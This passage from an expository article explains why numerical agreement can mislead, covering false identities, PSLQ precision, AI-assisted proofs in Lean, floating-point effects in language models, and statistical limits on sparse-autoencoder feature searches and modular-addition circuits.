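$$\frac{0}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{2}{1000} + \dots = \frac{1}{81}$$

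exactly. A blog post, *Close but no cigar*, traces the terms to the place where this fails. Since $\tanh\pi$ is less than 1 by 0.003728, or 1/268.2, $n\tanh\pi$ is less than $n$ by $n/268.2$. This shortfall is below 1 up to $n = 268$. At $n = 269$ it passes 1, and rounding down gives 267 instead of 268. Every later term is also too small. The sum is therefore less than 1/81 by about $1.1\times 10^{-269}$, and its 269th decimal is 6 where that of 1/81 is 7.

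Borwein and Borwein explain this with continued fractions. The continued fraction of $\tanh\pi$ begins

$$\tanh\pi = \cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{1}{267+\cdots}}$$

Cutting off the continued fraction of $\tanh\pi$ after one or two steps gives the fractions 1/1 and 267/268. A large entry, like the 267 here, means the fraction before it is an unusually good approximation. Borwein and Borwein prove that for any irrational number $\alpha$ in place of $\tanh\pi$, each fraction obtained this way gives a simple rational approximation to the sum. The error first appears around the term whose number is that fraction's denominator plus the next fraction's denominator. For $\tanh\pi$ and the fraction 1/1, that is term $1 + 268 = 269$.

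With this theorem anyone can make false identities to order, by looking for a number with a huge entry in its continued fraction. Borwein and Borwein use a relative of the number in the mile example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}/3}$, which exceeds 640,320 by less than a billionth. The next entry of its continued fraction is 1,653,264,929, and

$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{\lfloor n\,e^{\pi\sqrt{163}/3}\rfloor}{2^n} \approx 1{,}280{,}640$$

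is correct to about half a billion digits.

The formula for 1/81 would pass every numerical check described so far, unless somebody used enough digits. Let $S$ be the sum. The relation $81S - 1 = 0$ involves two numbers and a two-digit weight, so by the $n \times d$ rule four digits are enough to search for it. With the 250 digits available for $E_5$, PSLQ would return it after a sudden drop of well over 200 orders of magnitude. Its "return on investment" would be 89, where Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer ask for 2. These figures rule out an accident, which would have a chance of less than one in $10^{260}$. But they rest on treating the sums as random numbers, and $S$ lies close to 1/81 for a reason. A run with 300 digits would show that the relation is false, because $81S - 1$ would stay at $-9\times10^{-268}$.

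### Forty-two billion digits of π

More digits are little help with the last formula on Borwein and Borwein's list:

$$\left(\frac{1}{10^5}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-n^2/10^{10}}\right)^2 \approx \pi.$$

It is correct to more than 42 billion digits, and it is false.

Some agreement is to be expected. The area under the bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ is $\sqrt\pi$, and the sum approximates that area by rectangles of width $10^{-5}$. The surprise is how good the approximation is. The explanation is an exact identity for theta functions, which are sums of this type. For every positive $s$,

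$$\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-n^2/s} = \sqrt{\pi s}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\pi^2 s n^2}.$$

Set $s = 10^{10}$ and divide both sides by $10^5$. On the right, the term with $n = 0$ is 1, the terms with $n = 1$ and $n = -1$ are each $e^{-\pi^2\cdot 10^{10}}$, and the rest are far smaller still. So

$$\frac{1}{10^5}\sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-n^2/10^{10}} = \sqrt{\pi}\left(1 + 2e^{-\pi^2\cdot 10^{10}} + \dots\right).$$

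The extra term is about $10^{-42{,}863{,}000{,}000}$. It is positive, so the two sides of the formula for $\pi$ cannot be equal.

Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, attribute the accuracy to the fineness of the rectangles and not to the theta-function identity. The smoothness of the bell curve must also matter a great deal, because the same sum for $e^{-|x|}$, which has a sharp corner at zero, misses the true area by $1.7\times 10^{-11}$. Bradshaw and Vignat give several more false identities. In one, they replace the bell curve with $(1+x^2)^{-\lambda}$, and the error is at most about $10^{-136{,}440}$ for every $\lambda$ above 1/2. Another equates the sum of $n^2e^{-n^2/2}$ over all whole numbers with the sum of $e^{-n^2/2}$, and the two sums differ by only two parts in ten million.

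Nobody is likely to discover the error in the formula for $\pi$ by calculating more digits. It would take 43 billion digits of each term, and the terms stay large enough to matter until $n$ reaches about 31 billion. That is more than $10^{21}$ digits in all. It is much easier to change the width of the rectangles:

| Width of the rectangles | Excess over $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6.5\times10^{-4}$ |
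| 1/2 | $9\times10^{-17}$ |
| 1/10 | $3\times10^{-428}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | about $10^{-42{,}863{,}000{,}000}$ |

With a width of 1, the formula gives 3.1422, which is clearly not $\pi$. But someone would think to try this only if they already suspected that the sum approximates an area. The $n \times d$ rule gives no reason to try it, because it requires only two digits for a relation between two numbers with weights of 1.

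### What a proof adds

Agreement to many digits can rule out chance, but only a proof can rule out a near miss that has a mathematical reason. For practical purposes, some people accept a match without a proof. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, test whether language models can find closed forms (finite formulas built from standard constants and functions) for numbers with no known closed form. They show the model at most five significant figures of the target and accept an answer that agrees with up to 20 digits. Holding back digits is a sensible precaution, because a formula fitted to five figures will almost certainly fail on the next fifteen. A systematic near-match could still get through, so they call the accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures until somebody proves them.

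Proofs used to come years after such discoveries, but in 2026 AI systems began to shorten the delay. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI*, which Shalyt, Kalisch and colleagues (2026) published in July, consists of ten problems, most of them formulas for constants such as $\pi$ that anyone can check to thousands of digits. Two were open conjectures. One was that an integral along a curve associated with a knot equals $4\pi^2/85$, a value found by numerical experiment. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that a participant submitted a complete proof that this value is correct, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check down to the axioms.

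Sorani and colleagues also compared the supporting evidence that came with 137 solutions to the other eight problems. Experts found 6 per cent of the written proofs correct when the accompanying code only checked numbers, compared with 52 per cent when it used symbolic algebra and 38 per cent when it used Lean. Participants chose their own tools, so the difference may reflect who used which. Still, a successful numerical check was evidently very weak evidence that the accompanying proof was sound.

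Older conjectures fell as well. In 2014 Shashank Kanade and Matthew Russell used a computer to search for identities about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. One of their finds concerns two sorts of partition:

- those whose parts all leave remainder 1, 3, 6 or 8 on division by 9
- those in which parts two places apart differ by at least 3, and neighbouring parts that differ by 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3.

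For the number 6, there are four sums of each kind: 6, 3+3, 3+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1+1 of one kind, and 6, 5+1, 4+2 and 3+3 of the other. The conjecture was that the two counts are equal for every number. It and two related conjectures remained unproved for more than a decade.

*The three Kanade–Russell identities modulo nine* (Mizuno, 2026) proves all three. Mizuno had been giving the problem to each new AI model. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a useful way to rewrite one of the series involved, and in September GPT-6 Astra completed the proof and then formalized it in Lean. The final step compares two sets of three power series, one for the counts under the difference conditions and one for the counts under the remainder conditions. Both sets give the same value when substituted into a certain cubic polynomial. Shunsuke Tsuchioka had already shown that the counts under the difference conditions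 are never smaller than those under the remainder conditions. If even one were larger, the two values of the polynomial would differ, so all the counts must agree. Ernest Xia independently proved these three identities and two related ones at almost the same time.

A proof can also show where a formula comes from. Shalev (2026), in *Borwein–Bradley-type identities for Ramanujan-type series for $1/\pi^4$*, proves ten conjectures of Zhi-Wei Sun. One is that a complicated infinite series equals $126976\pi^2/945$. Shalev finds an identity in a free variable $x$ that holds wherever both sides are defined. At $x = 0$ it becomes a series for $1/\pi^4$ that J. Cullen discovered in 2010. Comparing the coefficients of $x^6$ on the two sides gives Sun's formula, so Cullen's series and Sun's formula, which had looked like separate numerical finds, both come from this identity. Comparing the coefficients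 of higher powers gives infinitely many more formulas.

Some conjectures are false, so a fair test has to allow for disproofs. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and asked for a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation. With a budget of 50 dollars per conjecture, the best model tested on the full set settled 147. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

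Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may not be the one they meant. Adamczewski rechecked the 147 results with a second program, which rejected submissions for five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect and accepted two others that the first program had rejected for lack of computing resources. Sorani and colleagues evaluated four Lean submissions for the $4\pi^2/85$ formula, and two of them did not state the theorem at all. A person still has to read the statement, the definitions and the axioms, although that takes far less time than checking the proof.

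## What takes the place of digits when the numbers are measured?

Checks on integer relations need constants that anyone can compute to as many digits as they like. Neural networks compute with far fewer digits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits, or about 2.4 decimal digits. The older float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7.2 decimal digits. Henry, Tang and Heinecke (2019) explain in *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* that the shorter format makes multiplication much faster and that training works well with it. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by up to one part in 256, compared with one part in 17 million for float32.

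By the counting rule, a relation between two numbers with weights up to 16 uses all of bfloat16's precision, since each weight takes four binary digits. Suppose one activation $a$ appears to be 5/7 of another activation $b$, so that $7a - 5b = 0$. There are 80 fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to 16. Rounding both activations can shift their ratio by one part in 128, and with that tolerance the 80 fractions cover about half of the range. So two unrelated activations have roughly an even chance of fitting such a relation.

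In float32 the chance falls to about one in 100,000. But an activation vector with 2,304 entries, like those of Gemma-2-2B, contains 2.65 million pairs, so about 25 of them would match by accident.

### What extra precision cannot remove

After training, a network's weights are fixed binary fractions, so a computer could calculate its activations for a given text to a thousand digits. This would remove rounding error, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because rounding removes each small number. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

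Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how often a language model's output changes with the hardware setting. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 settings, always taking the most probable next token. The outputs diverged on more than 90 per cent of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error determines which one is chosen, and everything after that token may change.

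*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) isolates the effect of arithmetic precision by running the same bfloat16 weights in bfloat16 and float32 arithmetic. For a small chat model, the outputs matched only 42 per cent of the time, although repeated bfloat16 runs always matched one another. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) uses a full float32 run as the reference for tracing how numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

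Even an activation computed to a thousand digits would be one network's response to one text. Retraining the network from different random starting weights would give different digits. Except in a few networks with exact structure, which the next section discusses, the later digits have no meaning to recover.

The tools for finding features vary in the same way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds.

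Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a latent had a close counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though some had one in almost every run and others in almost none. The latents that did not recur differed between runs but still spanned much the same region of activation space. Several sets of directions can describe that region about equally well, and more digits of precision would not help choose between them.

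The choice of inputs adds another error. A feature search usually compares averages, such as a latent's mean activity on favourable and unfavourable reviews. An average over 4,096 reviews has a typical error of 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, of the spread between individual reviews. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each value by at most 0.4 per cent, and those changes largely cancel in the average. Bfloat16 therefore has enough digits for this comparison, and a more accurate average would require more reviews.

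### Can noisy data show that a number is exactly special?

In theory they can, if there are enough of them. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, considers a coin with an unknown probability of heads and asks whether that probability is a rational number. The task looks hopeless. The observed share of heads is always a fraction, and any interval around it contains infinitely many rational and irrational numbers. Cover nevertheless gives a procedure that makes only finitely many mistakes:

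1. Put the special numbers in a fixed order. For the rationals it could be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on.
2. After $n$ tosses, draw an interval around the observed share of heads. Its half-width $\delta$ shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.
3. Find the first number on the list that lies in the interval, and note its position $i$.
4. If $i$ is at most a threshold $k$, declare that the probability equals that number. Otherwise declare that it isn't on the list.
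5. Raise $k$ slowly as the tosses accumulate, and revise the decision only at widely spaced times.

If the true value is 1/7, which is entry 18 in the list, the interval eventually becomes too narrow to contain any earlier entry but still contains 1/7. Once that has happened and $k$ has passed 18, the procedure always gives the right answer. If the true value is irrational, a mistake can happen only when it lies within about $2\delta$ of one of the first $k$ entries. The zones around these entries have a total length of at most $4k\delta$. If $k$ grows slowly enough for these totals to have a finite sum over all the decisions, almost every number falls into only finitely many of the zones. The exceptions are all irrational, and a number picked at random has probability zero of being one.

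Cover also tries the procedure on numbers revealed one decimal at a time, with a threshold of $9^n$ after $n$ digits. The first five digits of $\pi/10$ are .31415, and the first fraction on the list that agrees with them is 71/226, which is the old approximation 355/113 divided by 10. Its position on the list, 25,273, is below the threshold of 59,049, so the verdict is "rational". After nine digits, the first fraction that agrees is 51,464/163,815, at position 13.4 billion. This is above the threshold of 387 million, so the verdict changes to "irrational".

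People using the procedure never know whether they have made their last mistake. As a rule of thumb for a single decision, Cover suggests accepting a special value only if $i\delta$ is far below 1, where $i$ is in effect the search size and $\delta$ is the measurement error. He applies the rule to Wyler's formula for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The formula agreed with experiment to one part in a million, but Cover rejected it because he thought at least a million simpler formulas would come before it in any list drawn up without knowing the answer.

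With $n$ coin tosses, the measurement error $\delta$ is roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so recognising the $i$-th number on a list takes far more than $i^2$ tosses. For the thousandth number, that means many millions of tosses.

### How much error can PSLQ tolerate?

Feng, Chen and Wu, in *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data*, study the same difficulty for relations between several numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the true vector of $n$ numbers, scaled to length 1 with its largest entry $\alpha_n$ last, and suppose that it has a relation of length at most $M$. The user wants weights that bring the true weighted sum within $\varepsilon$ of zero. If PSLQ uses a suitable stopping threshold and returns weights of length below $M$, they are guaranteed to do this when the measured vector is closer to $\alpha$ than

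$$\frac{\varepsilon}{16\,M\,C\,n^{3/2}}, \qquad C = 2 + 2\sqrt{n-2+\frac{1}{\alpha_n^2}}.$$

$M$ is in the denominator because the weights multiply the errors in the input. A relation with larger weights therefore needs better data.

A weighted sum below $\varepsilon$ may still not be zero. To prove that the sum is zero, the user needs a gap, a positive number that every non-zero sum must exceed. Such a gap is known for algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, but not for numbers in general. Feng and colleagues note that without a known gap, nobody has a way to determine in finitely many steps whether a relation is exact.

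One of their examples is a double integral $t$ that satisfies

$$t - 5 + 4\log 2 - 16(\log 2)^2 + \pi^2 = 0.$$

An exhaustive search found a gap of about $6\times10^{-6}$ for weights up to 16. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the formula allows an input error of $2.6\times10^{-11}$, and PSLQ found the relation in 30 rounds. The $n \times d$ rule requires only about 7 digits here. The rule can also give too few digits. For a polynomial of degree 20 with coefficients up to 7,440, it gives 82, but the search failed with 82 digits and succeeded with about 98.

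Measured averages cannot reach such accuracy. The error of an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the number of examples, so each further decimal digit requires 100 times as much data. If the five numbers in the relation for $t$ were averages of quantities with a spread of about 1, seven digits would take $10^{14}$ independent examples, and the guaranteed accuracy would take more than $10^{21}$.

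### Examples as digits

Feature searches can avoid this work because they have an easier question to answer. To find latents that track sentiment, a researcher needs to know whether a latent's correlation with sentiment differs from zero, and the exact value hardly matters. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and two unrelated quantities have a correlation of 0. A chance match is a latent that is unrelated to sentiment but whose correlation in the sample happens to be far from zero.

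How far can luck carry it? Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, provides a convenient case, with an SAE of 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. For a latent with no connection to sentiment, the sample correlation scatters around zero with a spread of $1/\sqrt n$, here 0.016. The chance that it exceeds a value $c$ in either direction is roughly $e^{-nc^2/2}$. With $m$ such latents, the largest correlation should be near the point where this chance equals $1/m$, which gives

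$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times10.4}{4096}} \approx 0.07.$$

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a more general version, $\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(n-2)}}$, which also works when $n$ is small. When $m$ and $n$ are large, chance correlations are unlikely to exceed this limit, however the latents are related. In the Pythia case, the probability that any of the 32,768 latents produces a correlation above 0.07 by chance is at most about one in six. The theorem assumes that one of the two quantities follows a bell curve, so it is an approximation for favourable and unfavourable labels.

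The table gives the largest correlation expected by chance, both for that dictionary and for the 1.9 million latents that a search of all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would cover.

| Independent examples | 32,768 latents | 1.9 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Searching 58 times as many latents raises the limit only slightly, while the number of examples makes a great difference.

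A latent with a correlation of 0.2 in the 4,096 sentences is far beyond the limit. Its p-value is about $3\times10^{-38}$, and the search size is $10^{4.5}$. Multiplying the two gives an expected $10^{-33}$ chance matches this strong, so the find has about 33 digits to spare. This is the counterpart of the sudden drop in PSLQ. For a correlation $r$, the evidence in decimal digits is approximately

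$$\frac{n r^2}{2\ln 10} \approx \frac{n r^2}{4.6}.$$

At $r = 0.2$, every 115 additional sentences add a digit, which offsets a tenfold increase in the size of the search. At $r = 0.05$, a digit takes about 1,800 sentences. These digits take far fewer sentences than the digits of an average, because the evidence against luck grows in proportion to $n$, while the error of an estimate shrinks only with the square root of $n$.

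Chance produces false findings mainly among weak correlations. In this data set, any correlation above about 0.031 passes the customary 0.05 significance threshold, and about 1,600 of 32,768 unrelated latents would pass it by chance. But chance is easy to rule out when effects are strong and the examples are independent, so most of the false findings that remain should be systematic.

A latent for exclamation marks could easily have a correlation of 0.2 with praise, and its p-value would not distinguish it from a latent for sentiment. With 208,000 sentences, chance produces correlations only up to about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.2 would have a very low p-value whether it came from sentiment, punctuation or the length of the review.

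### Chance similarity between directions

Researchers also compare directions with one another, for instance to decide whether a latent from one SAE reappears in another. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Zhang's theorem covers this case too, with the number of dimensions $D$ in place of the number of examples. A random direction compared with $m$ fixed ones has a largest cosine, ignoring signs, of at most about

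$$\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(D-1)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{D}}.$$

For 73,728 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B this is about 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as reappearing if the other SAE has a direction whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. Their dictionaries have 16,384 latents, and the activation vectors of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 entries, so the limit for a random direction is a cosine of 0.16. The probability that a random direction reaches 0.7 with any particular latent is below $10^{-110}$. Chance therefore cannot explain the 75 per cent reappearance rate.

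But real directions do not spread evenly over all the dimensions. If they all lay in a 20-dimensional part of the space, the limit would be 0.80, and a cosine of 0.7 could arise by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the latents which almost never reappear effectively occupy about 60 per cent of the dimensions. This raises the limit only to 0.20. Chance still does not explain a close match, but both SAEs learned from the same activations and could have picked up the same irrelevant pattern.

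### When there is less evidence than there seems

Cover's procedure for coin tosses and Zhang's limit for correlations both assume independent examples. Tokens from the same text are far from independent. Imagine that the 4,096 sentences have 25 tokens each, and that a latent's activity on two tokens of the same sentence has a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. All the tokens in a sentence share one label. The 102,400 tokens are then worth only about

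$$\frac{102{,}400}{1+(25-1)\rho} \approx 7{,}900$$

independent examples. Suppose that a latent's activity has a correlation of 0.03 with the label. Someone who counted every token as independent would calculate a p-value below $10^{-21}$ and consider the matter closed. The correct figure is about 0.008, which roughly 250 of 32,768 unrelated latents would reach by luck.

Rare latents raise a different problem, because the evidence depends mostly on the number of examples in which they are active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that almost never reappear are active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, and the most stable ones on 0.44 per cent. A latent active in 0.18 per cent of 4,096 independent examples is active in about seven of them. Even if all seven were favourable reviews, the latent's correlation with sentiment would be only 0.04.

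With equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, the chance that seven random examples share a label is 1 in 64. Among 32,768 latents that are each active on only seven examples, about 500 would have active examples that all share a label by chance. The expected number falls to one only when each latent has 16 active examples.

Enkhbayar avoided the problem by keeping only the 512 most active latents before applying a procedure to control the false discovery rate. The ten highest-ranked latents were active on 5 to 74 per cent of the sentences, so each had at least 200 active examples. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may discard rare but important latents.

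Small sets of prompts provide little evidence for a search. One of the tests that Yuan and colleagues used has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. When they averaged 64 random runs per setting, one model's score varied more between hardware settings in float32 than in bfloat16, which they attributed to the small size of the test. The problem would be worse in a search through 32,768 latents with 30 prompts, where chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.72.

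The simple detection test for a latent's description is on a similar scale. It uses ten excerpts that activate the latent and ten that don't. A judge who tossed a coin for each excerpt would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score is worth six digits. A search through 32,768 latents uses up four and a half of them. If the pass mark were 15, about 680 meaningless descriptions would pass.

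## Do neural networks ever contain exact numerical relations?

Some small networks contain exact numerical relations, usually because researchers trained them on an exact task, such as arithmetic. For these networks, researchers can write down a formula for what a component computes, compare it with the actual numbers, and occasionally prove something about the result.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorized those pairs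 but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which are the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$, and does the same for $b$. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, for which there is a school formula:

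$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

To score a possible answer $c$, the network turns the result back by the angle $wc$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every wrong one. With only one value of $k$, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, nearly as high as the right one. The network used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

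Any list of 113 numbers is exactly a constant plus waves with the 56 whole-number frequencies $k$ from 1 to 56, so the discovery is how few of these frequencies the network uses, not that they are whole numbers. Its embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, had appreciable size at only six frequencies. In a random matrix, any given six would carry about 11 per cent of the total squared size. There are 32 million ways to choose six frequencies, but the chance that any choice carries even half of the total in a random matrix is below $10^{-1000}$, which makes the evidence as strong as that from a good PSLQ run.

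Yet later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six frequencies. The sixth is a real pattern in the embedding matrix, but that matrix alone would not have revealed that the network hardly uses it. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the other five by ablation. Removing any one of them from the output scores increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. The matrix that produces the output scores reads almost entirely from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

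The coefficients are much less exact than the frequencies. In the formula for $\cos(w(a+b))$, the two products should have weights of equal size. The measured sizes were 44.6 and 43.6 for $k=14$, and 60.5 and 65.5 for $k=52$, so they agree to between one and two digits. But when Nanda and colleagues replaced the output scores with the ideal formula, the loss fell by 80 per cent. The deviations therefore seem to be mostly noise, not signs of another method that the formula misses.

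*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same kind of structure in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs step by step. Interventions on the network's weights confirmed the structure.

### A dispute that exact frequencies did not settle

Researchers agree about the circles but not about how the network combines the two points. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock" and proposed that some networks use another, the "pizza". Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain it clearly. A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle $w(a+b)/2$. The network doubles that angle and gets the score

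$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is near the centre, so the score is close to zero for every $c$. The network then has to rely on other frequencies to determine the answer.

Yip and colleagues also worked out how the network doubles the angle, which earlier researchers had checked only by trying every input. For any angle $s$,

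$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max(0,\cos(s+\phi))\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(2s-wc).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of this area, much as the terms of the false formula for $\pi$ approximate the area under a bell curve. Setting $s = w(a+b)/2$ gives the score for $c$, apart from the factor in front.

The clock and pizza methods are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) shows on artificial data that each method's formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in scores made by the other method. An analyst who was satisfied with 81 per cent could therefore accept the wrong algorithm, however many examples there were. A more useful test is how much more variance the pizza formula explains when it is added to the clock formula. It adds 19 percentage points on artificial pizza data but at most 0.12 points in the trained networks, about the same as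 for pure noise, so those networks appear to use the clock method.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They study the first hidden layer, where a typical neuron computes

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$$

before its nonlinear step. They prove that if $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are equal in every neuron, the layer contains only the midpoint of the pizza method. If the two phases are independent, it contains both original points, which together trace out a torus, the surface of a ring. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly equal in three designs, including the one supposed to produce clocks. In one of Zhong's own clock networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons, just as they did in a pizza network.

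These results may be compatible, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* tests the output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the first hidden layer. Yip and colleagues had already noticed that supposed pizza networks produce scores much like a clock's. They attribute this to the network also using twice each main frequency, which compensates where the midpoint is near the centre. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to cover all the variants with a single, more abstract description, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

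### Whole numbers in hidden states

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) describes the closest thing to a literal search for integer relations inside a network. Its program, MIPS, tries to turn a trained recurrent network into short Python code. At each step, such a network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward. If the task involves whole numbers, the hidden states often lie on a lattice, though usually a skewed and shifted one with many points missing.

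MIPS recovers the lattice using Euclid's method. For example, if the states are one-dimensional with values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. Their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so the states are $0.2 + 1.5\times\{1,2,4,5\}$. In several dimensions, MIPS forms parallelograms (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) from the gaps between states and finds the greatest common divisor of their volumes. It then applies Euclid's repeated subtraction to the sides until they form a cell of that volume, and shortens them as far as possible.

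This procedure is sensitive to noise. If errors change two gaps from 1.5 and 3.0 to 1.51 and 2.99, Euclid's method gives remainders of 1.48, 0.03 and 0.01, and reports a spacing of 0.01. Almost any set of numbers fits a grid that fine. MIPS therefore treats remainders below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.1, it would stop at 1.48, close to the true spacing of 1.5. Errors also build up from one subtraction to the next, so MIPS works only with states from a small region.

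Nobody knows the right threshold or region in advance, so MIPS tries many, with thresholds from 0.001 to 1. It keeps the lattice with the smallest description length,

$$\log(1+|Z|^2) + \log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{AZ+b-X}{10^{-4}}\right)^2\right),$$

where $X$ is a hidden state, $Z$ is its list of whole numbers, and $A$ and $b$ define the lattice. A grid that is too fine makes the first term large, and one that doesn't fit makes the second term large. The "return on investment" used for integer relations balances the same two things.

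Once the states are whole numbers, MIPS looks for formulas that connect them. If the rule is linear, it fits the coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise it tries every formula of up to six symbols, with ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value, and accepts one that is right on 100 data points. With three symbols for variables and constants, there are about 141,000 such formulas. Even if a wrong formula had a 50% chance of being right on each point, it would pass all 100 with probability of about $10^{-30}$, so 100 varied points are more than enough to test this many formulas.

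A hundred test points are too few if the outputs hardly vary. For example, a task might be to output 1 when two whole numbers between 0 and 99 are equal, and 0 otherwise. A hundred random pairs contain no equal pair 37 per cent of the time, and then the formula "0" would pass.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, producing a program with 100 per cent accuracy for each. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded any task that their networks failed to learn. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 of the 62 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

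A correct program could still be hard to read. One program for summing the last five numbers had updates such as $-b+c+190$, because many different sets of whole-number coordinates describe the same lattice. When MIPS simplified the network's weights first, the code just stored the last five numbers and added them.

Michaud and colleagues also proved that one program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, after translating its code into Dafny, a language for formal verification. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network behaves the same way still comes from tests.

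### Replacing learned curves with named functions

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, learns a separate curve for each connection, whereas an ordinary network applies the same fixed function at every neuron and learns only the weights. *RPN* (2024) traces the KAN design to a theorem about writing functions of many variables in terms of functions of one variable. After training, a user can replace a curve with a named function, such as a sine, if the fit is good enough. If every curve can be replaced this way, the whole network becomes a formula.

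*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures how well named functions can describe such networks. For each active connection, it fits

$$s(u) = d + \sum_m a_m\,p_m(b_m u + c_m),$$

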